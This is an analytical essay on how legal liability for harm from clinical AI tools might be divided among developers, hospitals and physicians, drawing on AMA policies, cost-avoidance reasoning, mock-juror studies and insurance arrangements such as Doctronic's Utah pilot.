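Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to use a CT triage tool, which checks each head scan as it arrives and moves any with signs of bleeding to the top of the reading list. Such a product is realistic. The AMA counted 882 AI devices with FDA authorisation by May 2024, most of them in radiology, and many AI devices support screening or triage. After an update from the developer, the tool misses more brain bleeds than before. One patient's scan waits three hours in the ordinary queue because the tool missed the bleed. The radiologist, whom nobody had told about the fault, then reads the scan correctly, but the patient already has permanent brain damage.

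Under present law, the patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. The radiologist would reply that competent colleagues also read scans in the order of the list. The patient would have to prove that the hospital was negligent or, for a product liability claim, that the developer's update was defective.

Under the general principle of 2019, the developer looks most responsible. It made the change and could have tested the new version on old scans before releasing it. The hospital could have noticed that the tool was flagging fewer bleeds than the month before. The radiologist saw only a list. The principle provides no way of dividing the loss between developer and hospital, though, and the more specific clauses of the 2019 policy are hard to apply:

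- The autonomous AI clause may not cover the tool, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. But no physician checks the order of the list, and the order is what harmed the patient.
- The mandate clause depends on the hospital's rules. If radiologists could not read scans out of order, the mandate prevented them from reducing the risk, and the hospital must bear "all applicable liability". Taken literally, the developer that broke the tool would then pay nothing, which is a strange result for a policy based on control. "Applicable" may be meant to avoid it, perhaps by covering only the liability that would otherwise fall on the physician.

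The 2023 commitment would limit only what the radiologist owed. The 2024 policy protects the radiologist more directly, since the radiologist had no reason to know of the fault. Under that policy, those who develop or deploy health care AI should monitor it for drops in performance, which neither the developer nor the hospital seems to have done. The developer would also be liable for the harm if it had enforced a gag clause against another hospital that had discovered the missed bleeds.

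Under the October 2026 approach, each party would be responsible for its own part. Most naturally, the developer would be responsible for the update, the hospital for how it ran the tool, and the radiologist for the reading, which was correct. An indemnification clause in the hospital's licence, which the AMA objects to, could still make the hospital pay the developer's share. The laws that the AMA proposed in November 2026 would protect the radiologist, who used the tool as intended, make the hospital responsible for requiring the tool, and require the developer to carry insurance.

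Now change one fact. The day before, the radiologist had read a notice warning that the updated tool was missing bleeds.

Under the 2019 principle, the radiologist now knows the risk and may be able to avert the harm, for instance by opening every new head scan at once. If the hospital allowed that, the radiologist bears some of the liability. If the hospital forbade it, the mandate clause places the liability on the hospital, whose position is worse if it sent the notice itself and kept the requirement. Under the 2023 commitment to current legal approaches, the ordinary malpractice question is whether a competent radiologist with that warning would have kept to the list, and a competent radiologist probably would not have.

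The 2024 protection no longer applies, because the radiologist knew about the problem. That alone does not make the radiologist liable for the whole injury, since the patient would still have to prove malpractice and the developer would still have released a bad update. Under the October framework, the radiologist's own conduct would also be in question.

The November 2026 policy is the hardest to apply. In Bettelheim's account, protection depends on whether the physician used the tool as intended, with no mention of what the physician knew. If the developer told users in its notice to stop relying on the list, relying on it was no longer the intended use, and the physician loses the protection. But if the warning came from a colleague, the intended use had not changed, and a law based only on intended use would protect a radiologist who ignored the warning. Legislators could prevent this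 by adding the 2024 test, so that physicians had to show that they used the tool properly and had no reason to suspect a fault.

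## Does the proposal stand up to legal criticism and the evidence?

Ehrenfeld's principle resembles legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. The party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has a reason to do so if it has to pay for the resulting harm.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In an invented example, a tool that reads chest X-rays misses a certain kind of tumour, and these errors cause $2 million of harm a year across the hospitals that use it. The developer could fix this by retraining the model, for $200,000 a year. Physicians could catch the same errors by carefully rereading every X-ray the tool calls clear, which would take $1.5 million worth of their time a year. A liable developer would retrain the model to avoid the $2 million of claims, whereas liable physicians would reread the X-rays, at more than seven times the cost. In theory the physicians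 could pay the developer to fix the model, but thousands of them in different hospitals could hardly organise that.

The argument is even stronger when physicians cannot detect the fault no matter what they do. Holding them liable then prevents harm only if they stop using the tool.

Often, though, developer testing and physician checks both prevent some of the harm. In a revised version of the example, the developer's testing costs $200,000 and prevents 60% of the harm, and a quick check by physicians costs $300,000 and prevents half of whatever harm remains.

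| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Physicians only | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Developer only | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Both | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | $0.9 million |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and physicians act, so looking for a single cheapest cost avoider is a mistake here. If the developer bears all the liability, physicians have no legal reason to check, and the total is $1.0 million. If physicians bear it all, the developer has no legal reason to test, and the total is $1.3 million.

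One rule that would produce both precautions would make physicians liable for harm they cause by skipping a worthwhile check, and the developer liable for the rest. Malpractice law already does roughly the first part, but there is no realistic claim against the developer. On these numbers, the principle supports making developers easier to sue, but not a general shield for physicians.

No court will have figures this clear-cut. In a real case, the developer, the hospital and the physician would each hire an expert to testify that one of the others could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

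### The physician makes the final decision

Health technology companies object that the physician makes the decision. C.K. Wang, chief medical officer of the health data company COTA, told Politico that "there's only one licensed health care provider" in the room, and that physicians are liable for the decisions they make under their licence. Courts have mostly taken the same view of bad information from other sources, rarely excusing physicians whose substandard care resulted from an incomplete intake form, errors in the medical literature or a drug company's inadequate warnings.

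The best reply is that a licence gives the physician authority over the decision but no way to see how the tool works. Wang advises clinicians to really understand the technology they use, which is sensible if the developer has told them enough to do so, but many clinicians say they can't. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes a *JAMA Health Forum* article by Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins's business school, and two co-authors. Myers says doctors often complain that a tool is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, "and I don't know when or why".

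The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* makes this objection harder to answer because it calls AI "an augmenting tool that complements human judgment", a description Wang could accept. The AMA can reconcile that description with its position on liability if it accepts that physicians remain liable for errors a competent colleague would have caught. Its 2024 policy allows for that, but a law that protected every physician who used a tool as intended might not.

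### Physicians would check less, and patients would pay

Trial lawyers make a different objection. In 2024 Sean Domnick, president of the American Association for Justice, which represents them, told Politico that when people are absolved of responsibility, "everyday people bear the brunt of it". Domnick said AI already makes it "easier to just click, click, click". These comments opposed a congressman's idea for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions, but the objection applies to any shield for physicians, including the AMA's.

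Domnick is right that a liability shield removes one reason for clinicians to check a tool's output, but it's unclear how much good the checking does. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may rely too much on automated output (automation bias), particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give them more time.

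An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which Medical Economics summarised, goes further, arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, it also outperforms physicians and AI together. For such tasks, a physician who overrides the tool to be safe may harm the patient. However, some of the supporting studies used simulated examinations, and the argument doesn't apply where physicians still notice things the tool misses.

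Domnick's point about patients is harder to answer. The AMA wants developers and vendors to take responsibility, but if legislators passed the liability shield for physicians before the rest of its proposal, or without it, patients would bear the losses.

### Developers cannot control local use

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but doesn't control how a hospital uses it. The hospital may use the tool on patients unlike those in the training data, or send the alerts to a nurse who already gets hundreds a day. Making the developer pay for harm caused by those decisions would be unfair, and would give the hospital less reason to change them.

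Ehrenfeld's principle doesn't require holding developers liable when a hospital misuses their tool. He named the implementer as well as the developer, and the hospital is best placed to prevent its own misuse. Failures with two causes are more difficult. Suppose a hospital's patient population ages over several years and the model becomes less accurate. The hospital has the records that would reveal the problem, but the developer has the expertise to recognise and fix it.

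Hospitals and device makers disagree about who should monitor clinical AI tools, and each takes a position that suits its own interests. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. According to Politico, some hospitals consider the physician who makes the final decision responsible.

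Better records would help courts with some of these cases. Mello told Stanford HAI that hospitals should document which version of a model they are using and monitor the riskiest tools most closely. If a patient is harmed the week after an update, those records could help show whether the update or the hospital's settings caused the injury.

### What scholars propose

Most of the scholars discuss liability for medical AI in general and do not assess the AMA's proposal. In *JAMA* in 2019, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen predicted that malpractice law would push physicians towards standard care whatever the AI recommended. They also suggested four ways physicians could influence how the law develops. One, according to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, was to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it. Price has separately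 suggested that policymakers raise the standard of care for hospitals, so that hospitals would need procedures to ensure a model is competently developed and well validated before they use it.

Myers and the two co-authors also focus on the hospital. They want health care organisations to give physicians checklists for evaluating AI output, track which uses of AI lead to good outcomes, and train physicians on simulated cases. These measures would make the physician's job more manageable without changing who is liable.

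Mello is more sympathetic to physicians, who she told Politico "get left holding the bag". She expects courts to adapt some of their doctrines and wants hospitals to negotiate better contracts in the meantime, which is a more limited approach than asking legislators to protect physicians from liability.

Other commentary mainly describes where the law is heading. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), AI may change the standard of care, as the AMA also expects.

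The closest thing to an outside endorsement of the AMA came from Martin Hilbert, a University of California professor, who said in Bettelheim's article on the AMA's campaign, "You can't just hold the end user responsible." But Hilbert studies algorithms in society generally, and his remark doesn't support the particular laws the AMA wants.

### What mock jurors decide

Ehrenfeld assumes that physicians will be blamed when AI goes wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in several experiments, giving people an invented malpractice case and varying what the AI and the physician did.

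Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer ran an early study in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) and added German participants. They recruited German physicians as well as lay people because court-appointed experts in Germany usually have the most influence over whether a physician is found negligent. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 1,202 American lay people, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German lay people.

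Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI tool recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the physician either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was always harmed, and the participants knew that the physician's decision had caused it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

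| Tool's advice and physician's response | US lay people | German physicians | German lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

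All three groups judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, their ratings of accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. This fits poorly with the 2019 prediction that physicians who follow bad nonstandard advice are the most likely to be held liable.

This evidence also fits poorly with Ehrenfeld's warning that physicians would be afraid to rely on AI. People judged a physician who followed a harmful recommendation fairly leniently, and every average rating in the table is above the midpoint of 4. However, the German physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and a minority of respondents might have found against the physician even where the average rating was high.

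Radiologists did worse in an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 lay people considered two cases in which a radiologist missed something on a scan, a brain bleed in one and an abnormality in the chest in the other. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions:

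- The radiologist worked without AI.
- The AI also missed the abnormality.
- The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often the AI makes that kind of error.
- The AI found the abnormality.
- The AI found it, and participants learned the AI's error rate.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed. In the chest case, where the radiologist missed a lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI agreed with the radiologist.

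Telling participants the AI's error rates made them less likely to blame the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to one third if participants were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Giving error rates also reduced blame when the AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

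The 72.9% figure, which has attracted the most attention, has little bearing on Ehrenfeld's proposal. In that version the AI was correct and the radiologist overruled it, so there would be no reason to make the developer pay. In the more relevant version, the AI missed the bleed too. Half of the participants still sided against the radiologist, not many fewer than when there was no AI, so a faulty tool gave the radiologist little protection, which fits Ehrenfeld's complaint. But the radiologist had also looked at the scan and missed the bleed, which is a good reason for blame whatever the tool did.

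The error-rate results better support the AMA's demand that companies disclose performance data. Disclosure can give a physician reason to know of a weakness, but it helped with these jurors.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by changing how they work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the result, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly decided that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and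 after seeing the result.

Reading every scan twice takes time that many hospitals hoped AI would save. The study had no version without AI and none in which the AI missed the bleed. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, a second reading may not reduce liability when the AI misses the bleed, the situation closest to Ehrenfeld's concern.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. Patients then go through extra scans and follow-up care, and everyone pays for them. Ehrenfeld's "market killer" argument leaves out this drawback of physician liability. Fear of lawsuits may not only discourage physicians from using AI but also make them defer to it too readily.

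In the *JAMA Health Forum* article, Myers and co-authors cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than health care organisations, AI vendors or regulators. They argue that people think the physician controls the technology, and so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". This comparison is closer to Ehrenfeld's claim than the radiology experiments, in which participants judged only the radiologist. But the article is a viewpoint and reports no new experiment.

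These experiments don't measure how often physicians lose real cases. Participants read a short scenario alone, while jurors hear rival experts for days and then have to persuade each other. Judges dismiss some claims before trial, and most malpractice cases settle out of the public record. The experiments may still affect settlements, since lawyers decide what to offer partly by guessing what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, thinks the results are vital to that decision.

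A mock jury also can't settle who ought to pay. If jurors blame physicians for faults the physicians couldn't have detected, Ehrenfeld would say the jurors' instinct is wrong and the law should correct it.

### Safe harbours, contracts and insurance

Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican and urologist, suggested the safe harbour that Domnick opposed. In a letter to the head of the FDA, Murphy proposed protecting physicians and the AI products they use if both joined a surveillance programme that tracked patients' outcomes. The programme would produce information that nobody has now. But the safe harbour would protect the developer as well as the physician, which is almost the opposite of Ehrenfeld's principle, and an injured patient might be left with only the hospital to sue. Murphy had not introduced a bill when Politico reported the idea in early 2024. Bettelheim's November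 2026 articles on the AMA's campaign for legislation do not name a bill either.

Contracts can shift liability without new legislation from Congress. A large hospital chain has the bargaining power to obtain the indemnification clauses that Mello recommends, but a physician with a small practice probably has to accept the standard terms. Even large health systems are struggling to agree on terms for the newest tools. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

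A company can also buy malpractice insurance for its AI, as Digital Diagnostics did for its autonomous tool for diabetic eye disease. Digital Diagnostics also accepts liability for injuries from the tool. An insurer that expects to pay for a tool's mistakes has good reason to examine the tool before covering it.

The latest example is Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions in Utah and has also obtained malpractice insurance. Laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for companies testing new technology. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains how the service works. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next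 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician.

At that stage, no physician makes the final decision. Doctronic both develops the tool and runs the service, so liability does not have to be divided between developer and deployer. Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability, and saw Doctronic's insurance as a possible sign that more technology companies would accept some liability.

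Many physicians dislike the experiment. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt it, because the medicines can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The head of the board said its members had learned of the programme from the news. None of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor.

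The pilot is still too small to show much about liability. From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company says its AI agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. If so, no patient has yet had a reason to claim on the insurance.
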